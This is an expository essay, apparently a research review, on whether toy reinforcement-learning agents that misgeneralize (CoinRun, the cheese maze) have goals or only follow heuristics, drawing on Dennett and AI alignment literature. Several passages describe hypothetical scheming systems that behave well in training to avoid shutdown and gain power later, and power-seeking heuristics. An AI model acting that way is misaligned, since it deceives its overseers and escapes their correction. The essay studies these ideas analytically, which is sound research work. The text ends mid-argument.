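# Whether toy agents that misgeneralize pursue goals or follow contextual heuristics

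## The experiments and the terms of the dispute

Goal misgeneralization occurs when a machine-learning system in a situation unlike its training keeps its skills but uses them for something other than what its designers rewarded. The standard examples come from small neural networks that play simple video games. Researchers mostly agree about how these networks behave but disagree about whether they are pursuing the wrong goal, and much of that disagreement is about what a goal is.

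### CoinRun

The best-known example uses CoinRun, a game in which a character runs and jumps through a level from left to right, dodging enemies and obstacles, until it touches a coin. The game generates each level at random. *Understanding RL Vision*, a study of a network trained on the original version of the game, explains that this randomness forces the player to learn to recognize different kinds of objects, because it can't rely on a few memorized routes. The network received the game as color images of 64 by 64 pixels.

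Networks learn CoinRun by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by a score called the reward. In CoinRun, only the coin gives reward. The network usually has two outputs, the actor and the critic. The actor turns what is on the screen into probabilities over the possible moves, and this mapping from observations to actions is called the policy. The critic estimates how much reward is still to come. During training, the learning algorithm uses the critic's estimates to identify moves that turned out better than expected, and makes those moves more likely. After training, the critic no longer affects what the character does.

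Koch, Langosco and colleagues (2021), in *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained such a network for 200 million time steps on 100,000 levels, all with the coin at the far right-hand end. They then tested it on levels where the coin lay at a random, reachable spot. These levels are out of distribution, meaning that they differ systematically from the training levels. The agent generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level as competently as before, sometimes bumping into the coin on the way but often missing it. Langosco, Koch and colleagues presented a revised version in 2022 at ICML, a large machine-learning conference, as *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, and the term "goal misgeneralization" has remained in use.

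The network had no memory, neither recurrent layers nor a stack of earlier frames, so every move depended on the current image alone. At each step, the agent had to work out afresh what, if anything, it was pursuing.

The raw score is a misleading measure of how thoroughly the agent ignores the coin. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment and found that their agent got the coin in 59.13 percent of 50,000 test levels. But a baseline that cycled through three moves (right, jump right, and right and down), regardless of what was on screen, got it 55.50 percent of the time. The trained agent's advantage of 3.63 points could easily come from its skill at staying alive. In one level it jumped up and down against the right-hand wall forever, with the coin visible behind it.

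Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) tested the same point in a different way in *Goal Misgeneralization*. They trained their own CoinRun agents, using a different learning algorithm and a network that did have memory, and then made the coin invisible. The agents' average reward hardly changed. An agent that steered toward coins would have received less reward once it could no longer see them, so these agents collected coins only when the coins happened to be on their route.

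### The cheese in the corner

In the other experiment that recurs throughout the dispute, Koch and colleagues trained an agent to reach a piece of cheese in mazes whose walls changed from one level to the next. During training, the cheese was always in the top-right corner. At test time it could be anywhere, but the agent ignored it and went to the top-right corner.

They explain both results by saying that a position is easier to learn than an object. "Move as far right as possible" calls for simple actions, whereas going to the coin requires the network to find the coin first. This explanation fits CoinRun better than the maze. The maze-building algorithm joins any two squares by exactly one path, and the path to the corner often leads left or down along the way. An agent that only moved up and right would get stuck at the first dead end. So the maze agent has learned something more complex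 than a direction, but its behavior on ordinary mazes doesn't show exactly what.

The coin and the end of the level always coincide during training, so the reward fits both targets equally well and gives the network no reason to prefer the coin. This may seem to make the experiment unfair, but Koch and colleagues regard it as the whole difficulty, because some such coincidence is likely to go unnoticed in complicated environments.

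Training can produce a corner-seeking agent even if the cheese is not always in the corner. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) shows this with a simple calculation. Suppose that the cheese is away from the corner in a fraction α of training levels, and that the best possible score in any level is 1. A policy that always heads optimally for the corner loses nothing when the cheese is there and at most 1 when it isn't, so its average score is at most α below the best achievable. Real training stops at a policy whose average score is within some margin ε of the best, so it can stop at the corner-seeking policy if α is no larger than ε. The theorem establishes only that training can produce such a policy, because it doesn't account for which policies are easy for networks to learn.

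The same group then tried it in a new maze game where the favored corner was the top left. Under standard training, the failure persisted until the cheese lay away from the corner in about 10 percent of the levels. CoinRun seems to require fewer such levels. Koch and colleagues had trained further agents with the coin placed at random in 2, 3, 6 and 11 percent of levels, and Abdel Sadek and colleagues interpret the results as showing that 2 percent was already enough to prevent the problem.

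### Two ways to fail

Many trained systems fail when conditions change, usually because their skills don't carry over. This is capability misgeneralization, and it leaves the agent stuck or blundering about. Langosco and colleagues also show this in CoinRun, where the agent could no longer play properly after they altered the contrast of the images. In goal misgeneralization, the skills carry over but the agent still fails at the rewarded task, because it appears to be doing something else.

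Shah and colleagues produced both failures in a single agent. It was rewarded for visiting colored spheres in the right order in a three-dimensional world with obstacles, and it trained beside an expert bot that visited them correctly. When the researchers flipped the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map. When they left its view alone and swapped the expert for an "anti-expert" that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent steered around every obstacle and followed the bot from one penalty to the next, even though it could observe the running penalty. An agent that did nothing or moved at random would usually have scored 0 or 1, so this agent's skill at navigating made its score worse.

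Both failures differ from those caused by a badly chosen reward. In CoinRun, the reward was correct in every level, and the agent still scored poorly on it.

The two kinds of failure are harder to distinguish than the examples suggest. An agent that walks past coins evidently lacks the skill of going to them, so CoinRun could also be called a failure of capability. Shah and colleagues therefore count a failure as goal misgeneralization only if the system is capable of the intended task in the new setting, which provisionally means that a little tuning would enable it to do the task. The CoinRun agent probably meets this condition. Armstrong and colleagues trained an agent for a further 100,000 steps, compared with the original 200 million, using a reward for coins that their algorithm had inferred, and it then got the coin in 71.70 percent of levels. The usual description of the result is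 that the agent learned robust skills and a fragile objective. Critics question this description because it assumes that the agent has an objective that can be separated from its skills.

### One run, two descriptions

Two observers could describe the same run of a CoinRun level differently. One might say that the agent wants to reach the right-hand end, and the other that it moves right when it sees open ground and jumps when it sees an obstacle. The two descriptions predict the same moves on nearly all ordinary levels, so any difference that matters must show up elsewhere.

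The difference might show up in a level where the only route to the end leads left for a while. An agent heading for a destination should take the detour, while an agent with a simple habit of moving right should push against the obstacle. The difference might also show up at the end of the level, which Koch and colleagues have tested. For the 2022 version of their paper, they made the end wall permeable. An agent whose goal is to reach the wall should stop there, or come back after passing through. In all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall, it passed through and kept moving right.

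This result seems to give the habit explanation limited support. It rules out "reach the wall" as the policy's goal, but someone who favors the goal explanation can answer that the goal was to get as far right as possible, which predicts the same 114 runs. A single test of this kind can eliminate a particular goal, but some other goal will nearly always fit the result.

The researchers compared the critic's estimates on 950 images from different stages of CoinRun levels, some with the coin visible and some without. The estimates were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference. With the permeable wall in place, the critic's estimate peaked when the character stood just to the left of the wall, but the actor kept moving the character forward. The actor and critic are outputs of one network, trained together on the same reward, yet they fit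 different targets, neither of which is the coin. Anyone who thinks "the agent's goal" is a fact about the network therefore has to decide which part of the network it describes.

There are four main views of what such an agent has learned. On the first, a goal is a useful description, so if "it is heading for the right-hand end" predicts the agent's behavior well, the agent has that goal in the only sense that matters. On the second, a goal is a structure inside the network that represents an outcome and causes the behavior, so watching the agent gives at best indirect evidence of one. On the third, the agent has learned only contextual heuristics, which are tendencies to act in certain ways when certain features are present and which don't require it to represent an outcome. On the fourth, the agent has learned a shortcut, as image classifiers often do when they rely on a feature that happened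 to go with the right answer in training.

The experimenters chose the first of these views, in a careful form. Koch and colleagues write that a misgeneralizing agent "appears to optimize" a different objective from the one it was trained on. They equate that objective with a goal under the intentional stance, the philosopher Daniel Dennett's name for predicting a system by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. They do not assume that the network represents the objective explicitly. The 2022 version replaces this informal criterion with a calculation of whether a goal-directed policy or a mere input-output rule better explains the agent's path. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that this version never formally defines the low reward that must also be present. Shah and colleagues likewise require neither an internal representation of a goal nor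 a "desire" to pursue it.

Earlier discussion of the problem centered on mesa-optimization, in which training produces a network that itself runs an optimization process, such as a search for the actions that best serve some inner objective. The 2022 paper states that the work "does not demonstrate or address" mesa-optimization. An agent can misgeneralize without an inner optimizer, and the CoinRun results provide no evidence for or against one.

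### What hangs on the answer

Much of this caution disappears when others cite the work. *Institutional AI* (2026), a paper on governing AI systems, calls the goal misgeneralization studies, including CoinRun, the "most direct empirical evidence for spontaneous goal emergence". That claim is defensible if a goal is just a useful description of behavior, but the experiments do not establish it if a goal is an inner structure that steers behavior, because none of them included a test that could have detected such a structure.

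The vocabulary of goals is also applied to simpler behavior. *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026) treats CoinRun as the canonical case and describes a close relative in a language model. In the biased part of the model's training, the correct option was always A, and the paper describes the resulting policy as one that "pursues answer *position*". Picking the option labeled A requires no route-finding or recovery from obstacles, so it is hard to see what the word "pursues" adds to "picks".

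Whether an agent pursues a goal or follows heuristics matters to people deciding where to deploy it, because the answer should help them predict its behavior. An agent pursuing a goal should find new routes to it when the old ones close, whereas an agent following heuristics should fail when the cues that trigger them are missing or out of place. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, focus entirely on prediction. They trained 108 agents to find objects of a particular shape and color in mazes, some to find one object and others to find two in succession. They then placed each agent in mazes containing two objects, often ones it had never been rewarded for reaching. For each agent, they assigned every object a number, and the difference between two objects' numbers determined the odds of the agent choosing one over the other. Numbers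 fitted to three quarters of the pairs correctly predicted the more frequent choice in about 90 percent of the remaining pairs.

This result gives reasonable support to describing agents by what they favor, because these agents were mostly consistent about unfamiliar objects even though nothing in training required it. It is weaker evidence about how they work internally. A network with a strong tendency to approach crosses and a weaker one to approach red things would also produce an orderly ranking, and Brown and Young found that shape tended to count for more than color.

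The coin experiment interests people outside the field because it bears on risk. Koch and colleagues argue that an incompetent system can cause only accidental damage, while a capable system with the wrong objective can steer into arbitrarily bad states and becomes more dangerous as it becomes more capable. Shah and colleagues extend this to a hypothetical system that behaves well in training only because it knows that its overseers would otherwise shut it down. That scenario requires a system that represents an outcome and plans around the people in the way, which is more than a system that can usefully be described as having a goal. An agent that runs right does not show that training produces such systems. Shah and colleagues also caution that they designed many of their examples to display the failure, so the examples reveal little about how often it occurs in practice.

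The philosophical paper *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) argues that advanced systems guided by context-sensitive heuristics could still be dangerous, because training selects heuristics for their usefulness, and gaining power is useful for many purposes. A person can similarly develop a habit of seeking influence over others without a long-term plan to gain it.

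## Goals as whatever best predicts behavior

Koch and colleagues took their notion of a goal from Dennett, who argued that a system has beliefs and desires if treating it as though it does reliably predicts its behavior. Applied to goals, this view is usually called instrumentalism. It holds that attributing a goal to a system is justified when doing so is useful for prediction, whatever is inside the system. Dennett meant this as an answer to whether a system has goals, though it can seem to dodge the question, and it holds up better than it first appears to.

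### Three ways to predict a machine

*True Believers* (Dennett, 1981), later a chapter of *The Intentional Stance*, describes three strategies for predicting what something will do. In the physical stance, you apply the laws of physics to what the thing is made of and what is acting on it. This should work for anything in principle but is often hopeless in practice. In the design stance, you assume that the thing will work as designed. Almost anyone can predict when an alarm clock will ring this way, without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. But if the clock stops working as designed, for example because someone has pumped it full of liquid helium, you have to go back to the physical stance.

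When you take the intentional stance toward a system, you treat it as a rational agent. You work out what it ought to believe, given its place in the world and its purpose, then what it ought to want, and you predict that it will act on those beliefs to get what it wants. People predict each other this way all the time, and Dennett points out that it also works on a chess computer. You can predict that the computer won't take your knight by assuming it knows that it would then lose its rook and doesn't want to. This rarely singles out one move, but it can narrow a long list of legal moves to perhaps half a dozen reasonable ones.

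You could take any of these stances toward the CoinRun network. The nearest thing to the physical stance is to feed an image through the network's weights (the numbers that training adjusted) and calculate the probability of each move. This gives an exact answer but very little insight. In the design stance, you would predict that an agent built to collect coins will go for the coin, but you would be wrong on the test levels.

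The intentional stance predicts behavior better, but only if applied carefully. Dennett's method starts from what a system ought to want given its purpose, which would again be the coin. He allows for strange or harmful desires, but requires a special explanation of how the system came to have them. CoinRun has one, because the coin was at the end of the level throughout training.

### What makes a pattern real

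Dennett (1991) argues in *Real Patterns* that a useful description, such as a goal, can also pick out something real. Using an idea from the mathematics of randomness, he counts a pattern as real if some description of the data is shorter than a bit-by-bit list, even if nobody has thought of that description. Suppose a picture has ten rows of ninety dots, each black or white. Listing every dot takes 900 bits. If the dots form alternating black and white bars with a few errors, it takes far fewer bits to give the rule for the bars and list the exceptions. As random errors are added, the list of exceptions grows until using the rule no longer shortens the description.

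An observer can therefore choose which real pattern to use, but not whether a pattern exists. You might prefer a simple pattern with many exceptions to a complicated one with few, depending on how much errors matter to you and how much calculation you can do. Dennett points out that two people who bet on the next dot using different real patterns can both get rich. Astrologers also have an elaborate system of patterns, but he notes that nobody has got rich by betting on it.

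His larger example is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that turn on or off according to a fixed rule about their neighbors. In principle, you could arrange the cells into a computer that plays chess. Someone could then predict the grid by calculating the states of a few trillion cells over a few hundred thousand steps, but someone who realized it was playing chess could instead work out White's best move. The second prediction would sometimes be wrong, because the program might play badly or stray cells might break the computer. But it takes far less effort, and it depends on a regularity that is really in the grid.

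Dennett also argues that a process can produce a pattern without containing a similar one. He produced the same sort of bars in two ways. One program printed clean bars and added noise. The other scattered black dots most thickly around five positions, then repeatedly picked a small window at random and turned all the dots in it to the majority color. The second program never contained clean bars. Similarly, a system might reliably act as if it had a goal without containing anything that resembles a statement of the goal, though realists about goals reject this inference.

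### The stone, the thermostat and the Go player

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, compare three cases that Dennett also uses in *Intentional Systems Theory* (2007), including a falling stone and a thermostat. Newton's laws predict the stone's path more easily than the assumption that it wants to reach the ground, which would still leave you to explain why it follows a parabola. For the thermostat, neither kind of description has much advantage, because the rule "if the temperature is below the setting, start heating" is about as simple as the goal "keep the temperature close to the setting".

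Their game-playing computer is AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go. AlphaGo normally searches through possible continuations before it moves. Without the search, its policy network chooses a move based on the current position, and AlphaGo still plays at a high level. A mechanical description of this network would consist mostly of a huge list of apparently arbitrary weights, while the description "it wants to win at the game of go" is only a few words long.

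This comparison makes the goal look somewhat more useful than it is. "It wants to win" helps you predict a move only if you know the rules and can work out which moves are good, so a beginner could predict very little with it. Still, a strong player who had never seen the weights could predict much of the network's play, while someone given the weights on paper would have to do all the arithmetic to predict any of it.

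On the instrumentalist view, a system can have a goal without looking ahead, so the CoinRun agent might have one even though its network has no memory and reacts only to the current image. But the agent seems closer to the thermostat than to AlphaGo, because "move right, and jump if something is in the way" is about as short as "get to the right-hand end". The maze agent is a better candidate for having a goal. The correct turn at a junction depends on the layout of the rest of the maze, so a rule listing the turns would be long, while "it is heading for the top-right corner" is short and usually correct.

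### How the misgeneralization papers define a goal

The terms Langosco and colleagues use reflect this view. They call the training reward the "intended objective" and the different reward that the agent appears to optimize in the new setting its "behavioral objective". For each experiment, they propose a behavioral objective that fits what the agent did. They acknowledge that others might fit too, but say that showing a plausible one exists is enough for their purposes.

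One of their games shows both the appeal and the looseness of defining a goal as whatever best predicts behavior. The agent earned reward only for opening chests, and each chest used up one key. Chests outnumbered keys two to one in training, and keys outnumbered chests two to one in the test. The agent routinely collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests, although the surplus keys were useless and collecting them delayed its reward. "It is after keys" describes this behavior well. But Koch and colleagues had noticed that the agent sometimes spent the rest of the game trying to collect the keys it already held, which the game displayed in a corner of the screen. Someone who thought the agent wanted to own keys would not have predicted this, but someone who thought it wanted to reach anything that looked like a key might have.

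Shah and colleagues offer a definition that applies to any learning system, including those trained without rewards. It rests on two ideas:

1. A model is *capable* of a task in a given setting if it could quickly be tuned to perform the task well there, compared with learning it from scratch.
2. A model's behavior is *consistent with a goal* in a given setting if the model already performs the corresponding task well there, with no tuning.

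A goal is a train goal if it is consistent with the model's behavior in training, and a test goal if it is consistent with the model's behavior in the test setting. A model can have several of each. Goal misgeneralization occurs if, in the test setting, the model is capable of the intended task but its behavior is consistent with some other goal and not with the intended one. The definition depends only on how well the model performs or could perform, so it sets no conditions on the model's internals.

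In CoinRun, getting the coin and reaching the end of the level are both train goals, because the trained agent does both reliably. Reaching the end is still a goal in the test, because the agent still does it reliably. Shah and colleagues also want an attributed goal to involve a non-trivial task, and getting through an obstacle course seems to qualify.

Whether getting the coin is still a goal is not clear-cut. Armstrong and colleagues' agent got the coin in more than half of the test levels, but their mindless baseline got it in nearly as many, so this rate is not evidence of even moderate success. The capability condition is even vaguer. Their brief additional training certainly counts as quick, but the definition sets no threshold for performing "well", and the agent still failed to get the coin in more than a quarter of levels.

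In the invisible-coin experiment, Shah and colleagues relied on a more demanding idea of a goal than the one they wrote down. Under their definition, an agent that ran into every coin by luck would count as behaving consistently with the goal of getting coins. Hiding the coin tests whether the agent's success depends on seeing it, which the definition leaves out.

### Whether goals become too cheap

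One objection to this view is that almost anything could have a goal. Dennett raises it himself, using the lectern in his lecture hall as an example. If we suppose that the lectern believes it is at the center of the civilized world and wants above all to stay there, we correctly predict that it will stay put. He replies that we already knew what the lectern would do and made up the beliefs and desires to match, so attributing them to it gave us no new power to predict.

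In *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024), MacDermott, Fox and colleagues turn Dennett's idea into a numerical measure that supports this reply. They measure how much better you can predict a system's choices by assuming that it pursues a certain goal, to some degree of competence, than by guessing at random. In their example, a mouse can go left or right, with cheese on one side. A mouse that always goes toward the cheese scores 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2), one that goes toward it 80 percent of the time scores 0.19, and one that moves at random scores 0. The maximum score for one decision is the logarithm of the number of options. A lectern has only one option, so its score is always 0, the logarithm of 1. MacDermott and colleagues also prove that a system always scores 0 for an outcome it can't affect.

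This excludes the lectern but not the thermostat, which has two options and switches between them very predictably. The measure compares a goal with random guessing, but the dispute about CoinRun is whether the agent pursues a goal or follows a simple rule, and both predict its behavior much better than random guessing.

Dennett grants even the thermostat a goal, but a very thin one that is hardly about heat at all. The same mechanism, connected to a different sensor and switch, could regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train. Suppose you improve it so that it can see people shivering, infer from being in Winnipeg in December that it is probably somewhere cold, and buy its own fuel from the cheapest reliable dealer. With each improvement, the device could do fewer other jobs, and what its internal states are about becomes more definite. Dennett thinks people differ from thermostats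 only in degree, though the difference is very large. The CoinRun agent would be near the bottom of this scale, since it sees only a small picture and can only move a character around.

The philosopher Jonathan Bennett proposes a stricter test in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*. An animal seeks food in many different ways, in response to many different stimuli. Bennett points out that a purely physiological account is unlikely to find anything these behaviors share with each other but not with behaviors unrelated to food. They have only their goal in common. A basic thermostat seems to fail this test because one mechanism accounts for everything it does. The maze agent has a fair chance of passing, since it goes up, down, left and right in different mazes, and what these moves have in common is that they lead to the corner. The CoinRun agent's moves have something simpler in common,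 since nearly all of them go right.

A deeper version of the complaint is that attributing goals may only reflect our ignorance. An engineer who understands the thermostat completely doesn't need to say that it wants anything. Dennett credits the philosopher Robert Nozick with extending this argument to people. Martians with unlimited powers of calculation could predict every human movement from physics alone, so perhaps people have beliefs only from the point of view of less intelligent observers. Dennett answers that the Martians could predict exactly how a stockbroker's fingers will move while ordering 500 shares of General Motors, but might not notice that countless other movements, or another broker, would have had the same effect on the market. Likewise, someone who calculated every value in the maze network could predict each of the agent's steps and still not notice that it would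 have reached the same corner from a different starting point.

### When several goals fit

The same training data can fit very different preferences, as Shah and colleagues show with a flight-booking assistant. The assistant looks for weights on price, number of stops and flying at night that reproduce a customer's past choices. The customer's real weights are −1, −5 and −3, so she dislikes all three, stops most of all. In each of her two past choices, she took a nonstop flight over two flights with one stop. The weights 1, −5 and 2 reproduce these choices equally well, but an assistant that learned them would book expensive night flights.

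Here you could settle the matter by opening the program and reading the three weights. In CoinRun, there is no known list of preferences to read, so we have to infer the agent's goal from its behavior. The best description may also be a mixture. Shah and colleagues trained an agent to collect apples while avoiding monsters, in 25-step games where monsters were almost always around. Shields protected it from the monsters but earned no reward. In 200-step games, the agent kept collecting shields after the monsters were gone, but less eagerly than if it had always preferred shields to apples, so they place its goal in the middle of a spectrum.

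A false belief, rather than a strange desire, could explain the CoinRun agent's behavior. Perhaps the agent wants the coin but believes that it is always at the right-hand end. Dennett's rules count against this reading, because he assumes that a system knows the relevant facts its senses make available, and the coin is often in plain view. A false belief therefore needs a special explanation, as a strange desire does, but the training history can explain either one, because the coin was always at the right-hand end during training.

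Dennett accepts that some of these ambiguities can never be resolved. In *Real Patterns*, he imagines two people, Brown and Jones, who interpret a woman, Ella, differently. Both interpretations are compact and reliable over the long run, but they disagree about a few crucial cases, including whether she will kill herself. Whoever gets that wrong can treat it as noise, as both have done with earlier mistakes, and Dennett thinks there may be no deeper fact about which of them described her real beliefs. This is hard to accept if you want to know what a system will do when the stakes are high, because two equally good interpretations can disagree about those cases.

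Dennett considers the problem negligible in practice for people, because they do so many different things that two very different interpretations are unlikely to fit all of them. He borrows an analogy from the computer scientist John McCarthy, who observed that the longer a coded message is, the less likely it is to have two unrelated solutions. A CoinRun agent does very few different things, so the ambiguity is worst in the toy agents that researchers have studied most. Researchers can still observe more varied behavior by designing new levels, as Langosco and colleagues did with the permeable wall.

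### Where nobody has looked

For 100,000 levels, "it wants the coin" was an excellent description of the CoinRun agent, because it was short and predicted where the agent would go. The description failed as soon as someone moved the coin. If goals are whatever best predicts behavior, one can reasonably ask whether the agent had the wrong goal all along or acquired it when the levels changed.

One possible reply is that a goal has to fit everything a system is disposed to do, including what it would do in situations that never arise. *AI Wellbeing* (2025), a philosophical paper about whether AI systems can have beliefs and desires, attributes this kind of view to dispositionalists and interpretationists. Dispositionalists hold that having beliefs and desires consists in being disposed to behave in certain ways, while interpretationists such as Dennett emphasize whether someone could make rational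 sense of the behavior. On either view, "it wants the coin" was false during training, because the agent was already disposed to run past a coin in the middle of a level, even though nobody had yet seen it do so.

Shah and colleagues instead define goals relative to a setting, so getting the coin was one of the agent's goals in training but not in the test. They note that an agent's behavior therefore doesn't reveal a single objective. You can check for a goal of this kind by watching the agent, but finding one doesn't guarantee how the agent will behave in the next setting. A goal defined by all the agent's dispositions would tell you about that behavior, but you can't establish that the agent has one by watching it in training. Shah and colleagues also acknowledge that their framework doesn't predict whether training will produce the intended goal or another one, only that both are possible.

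An instrumentalist can fairly reply that rules have the same weakness. "Moves right and jumps over obstacles" also summarizes past behavior and could fail on a new kind of level. Goal descriptions do sometimes carry over to new cases, as Brown and Young's rankings of objects did. How often this happens is an empirical question, and success within one family of mazes is weak evidence about a very different environment.

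The problem can get harder with language models. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* recommends attributing beliefs to them pragmatically, through the intentional stance.

This 2025 paper also warns that this is sometimes much harder than with people or animals, because a change of context easily alters what a model seems to believe, and a model may respond to the description of a situation by playing a role. A CoinRun agent is at least steadier, since its weights are fixed and it has no memory. The paper adds that an explicit internal representation might be enough to show that a system believes something, but isn't necessary.

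An instrumentalist can take an interest in a network's internals without defining goals in terms of them. Millhouse (2021) thinks Dennett's account leaves it unclear how real his patterns are, and proposes a stricter criterion, under which a physical system properly instantiates a pattern only if a short computer program could translate the system's states into that pattern. If the translation must be long and contrived, the pattern comes more from the interpreter than from the system. Under this criterion, whether a game-playing network has a goal could depend on its internal workings, even when its behavior fits the goal perfectly.

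## Goals as structures inside the network

Under Millhouse's criterion, a network's internal workings can affect whether it has a goal. Realists about goals go further, holding that having a goal is a fact about a system's internal structure, and that this structure causes the behavior an observer would describe as pursuing the goal. On this view, two networks could make identical moves on every level anyone has tried even if only one of them has a goal.

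Realists disagree about what structure a network must have to count as having a goal. A network could easily meet a lenient standard and fail a strict one, so much of the dispute about toy agents depends on which standard you choose.

### Search with an explicit objective

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) sets the strictest standard in common use. It counts a system as an optimizer only if the system internally searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score highly on an objective it explicitly represents. A chess program that looks ahead through possible moves and scores the resulting positions is an optimizer. Hubinger and colleagues call a trained network that works this way a mesa-optimizer, and its objective a mesa-objective. They chose "mesa" as the opposite of "meta".

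Behavior alone can't make something an optimizer. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but only its designer searched for a way to do that. Hubinger and colleagues grant that even a bottle cap arguably has a behavioral objective, but it may be just the uninformative "behave like a bottle cap".

In an interview with the podcast AXRP (2021), Hubinger says he wants a definition based on internal structure because he wants to know how likely training is to produce optimizers. If one network searches and another runs a set of heuristics, but both behave identically in training, the reward can't favor either. Which one training produces then depends on its inductive biases, meaning its tendency to arrive at some internal solutions more readily than others. Hubinger thinks the two networks would behave very differently in new situations.

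His example is a network that learns to solve mazes with a green arrow at the exit. If you later move the arrow, the network might go to the exit or to the arrow. Both possibilities involve a goal, and moving the arrow is enough to tell them apart. Like the cheese experiment, the example shows that behavior in training is consistent with more than one goal. It doesn't show that a network that searches would behave differently from one that doesn't.

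Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge a related gap in a footnote. They assume that search gives a system enough structure to have a coherent objective, but say it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for one.

### Goals without a separate search procedure

Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022) use a less demanding definition in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*. They say a policy plans toward internally represented goals if it consistently chooses behavior by predicting whether that behavior will lead to certain favored outcomes.

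Their clearest example is PlaNet, an agent with three learned parts. One estimates the current state of the world, one predicts how an action will change it, and one estimates the reward in a given state. Before acting, PlaNet generates many sequences of actions, predicts where each would lead, and estimates its total reward. If the reward part has learned to recognize desirable outcomes reliably, those outcomes are PlaNet's goals.

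PlaNet would probably meet the stricter standard too. Model-free policies, such as the CoinRun and maze agents, may meet only the looser one, because they have no built-in machinery for predicting consequences. Ngo and colleagues think that a single network could still represent outcomes, predictions and plans implicitly, in its weights and its activations (the values it computes as it runs), but they consider it an open question how far existing networks do this. The evidence they cite includes agents in a car-racing game that learned to predict the results of their actions as a by-product of learning to drive, and signs of planning in agents that solve puzzles such as Sokoban.

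This standard still requires the policy to use predictions to choose its actions. The CoinRun network contains a prediction, the critic's estimate of future reward, but the actor doesn't use it to choose moves. So finding a prediction in a network doesn't show that it guides the agent's actions.

### The goal slot

A system might represent a goal that can't be replaced with another. Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* (2023), a report on whether AI systems might fake good behavior during training, describes two ways that goals might relate to the rest of a system. With "clean" goal-directedness, the system has something like a goal slot and a separate engine, which consists of its knowledge of the world, its reasoning about means and ends, and its other abilities. If you put a different goal in the slot, the same engine works toward it. With "messy" goal-directedness, the pursuit of goals emerges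 from a tangle of heuristics, impulses and desires that particular situations set off. It may then be impossible to separate what the system wants from what it can do.

Carlsmith thinks people are somewhere in the middle. They often make a decent first attempt at an unfamiliar task, which suggests they have a reusable engine. But someone may have no desire for a cookie until they pass the jar and find themselves grabbing one. People's values can also affect how well they do a task. Suppose Bob and Fred, who are equally intelligent and fit, apply for a job on a factory farm. Bob loves animals and wants to donate his wages to animal welfare, while Fred simply enjoys the work. Fred will probably be better at it, because Bob's compassion will distract him.

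A tangle of heuristics is also an internal structure, so evidence against goal slots isn't automatically evidence against realism. But a realist who accepts messy goals has to say when a tangle amounts to a goal. Abel and Ho (2026) help somewhat in *The syntax and semantics of goals* by emphasizing that goals control rational behavior, overriding habits where necessary, and combine with other goals and with new knowledge. Someone who wants to run the Boston marathon and avoid injury can combine these into the goal of running it uninjured, and will lengthen their practice runs more gradually. If they learn that stretching prevents injuries, they will start to stretch. Abel and Ho don't claim that these properties are necessary and sufficient for having a goal.

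Combining goals is different from combining behaviors. In one of their examples, a rat has two good routes to a big cheese, one by way of a small blue cheese and the other by way of a small pink one. If the rat averaged the two routes, it might walk straight to the big cheese and miss both small ones. A rat that combined the goals would collect all three cheeses.

The maze agent does well on part of this test. It behaves as though it combined a fixed destination with the layout of a maze it has never seen. But it cannot take on a second goal, and researchers can give it new information only by changing its input image.

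### What an inner goal would predict

Realists care about internal structure mainly because it would explain why we should expect an agent to find a new route when its usual one is blocked. An agent that chooses actions by where they lead would find the new route even if training had never rewarded it. A summary of past behavior, such as "it has always gone to the corner", gives no reason to expect this.

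Finding an inner goal would also indicate which improvements might backfire. Ngo and colleagues imagine an agent that plans like PlaNet but systematically misestimates reward. If it gets better at predicting the consequences of its actions, it will blunder less, but it may also pursue the wrong outcome more effectively.

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) points out that an agent on a grid may miss its target while acting sensibly on mistaken beliefs about where things are. Someone who counted only successful arrivals could wrongly conclude that such an agent had no goal. The researchers therefore decoded a map of the grid from the activations of GPT-OSS-20B, a language model, and checked whether the model's moves made sense given that map.

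*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) argues that systems can pursue the same goal through different mechanisms, so they may have no internal feature in common. Part of the goal may also lie outside the system. For example, a mouse may be looking for cheese even though it is aware only of looking for something yellow. These are serious problems for a test meant to detect goals in any network, but they matter less for finding out what makes a single maze network turn toward the corner.

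Rajcic and Søgaard also tried to detect goals directly. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two classification tasks, then trained another classifier to tell from a network's raw weights which task it had learned. This classifier did no better than chance, and they conclude that networks don't encode goals directly. This is weak evidence about agents, because the small networks only sorted data points into categories and had no outcomes to pursue. The test also used only the weights, and a goal might be much easier to find in the activations.

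Rajcic and Søgaard cite a finding in mice that is more awkward for realists. The animals' brains represented their progress through a task at each step, and Rajcic and Søgaard take this to mean that a mouse can reach a goal without explicitly representing it. This structure is real and guides behavior, but it isn't a goal by the standards of Hubinger or Ngo and their colleagues.

### Belrose and Pope's attack

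*Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (Belrose and Pope, 2024) contains the most direct attack on realism about goals. The essay sets out to rebut an argument that advanced AI systems are likely to become schemers, which behave well in training so as to gain power later. According to this argument, a schemer could have almost any long-term goal, while a system that behaves well for other reasons needs a fairly specific one, so there are more ways to end up with a schemer.

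They reply with a parody. Suppose a network learns to add four-digit numbers from 992 examples. There are about 100 million such problems, and nearly all the functions that fit the 992 examples give wrong answers to most of the others. If you just counted functions, you would expect the network to fail on new problems, but in practice such networks generalize.

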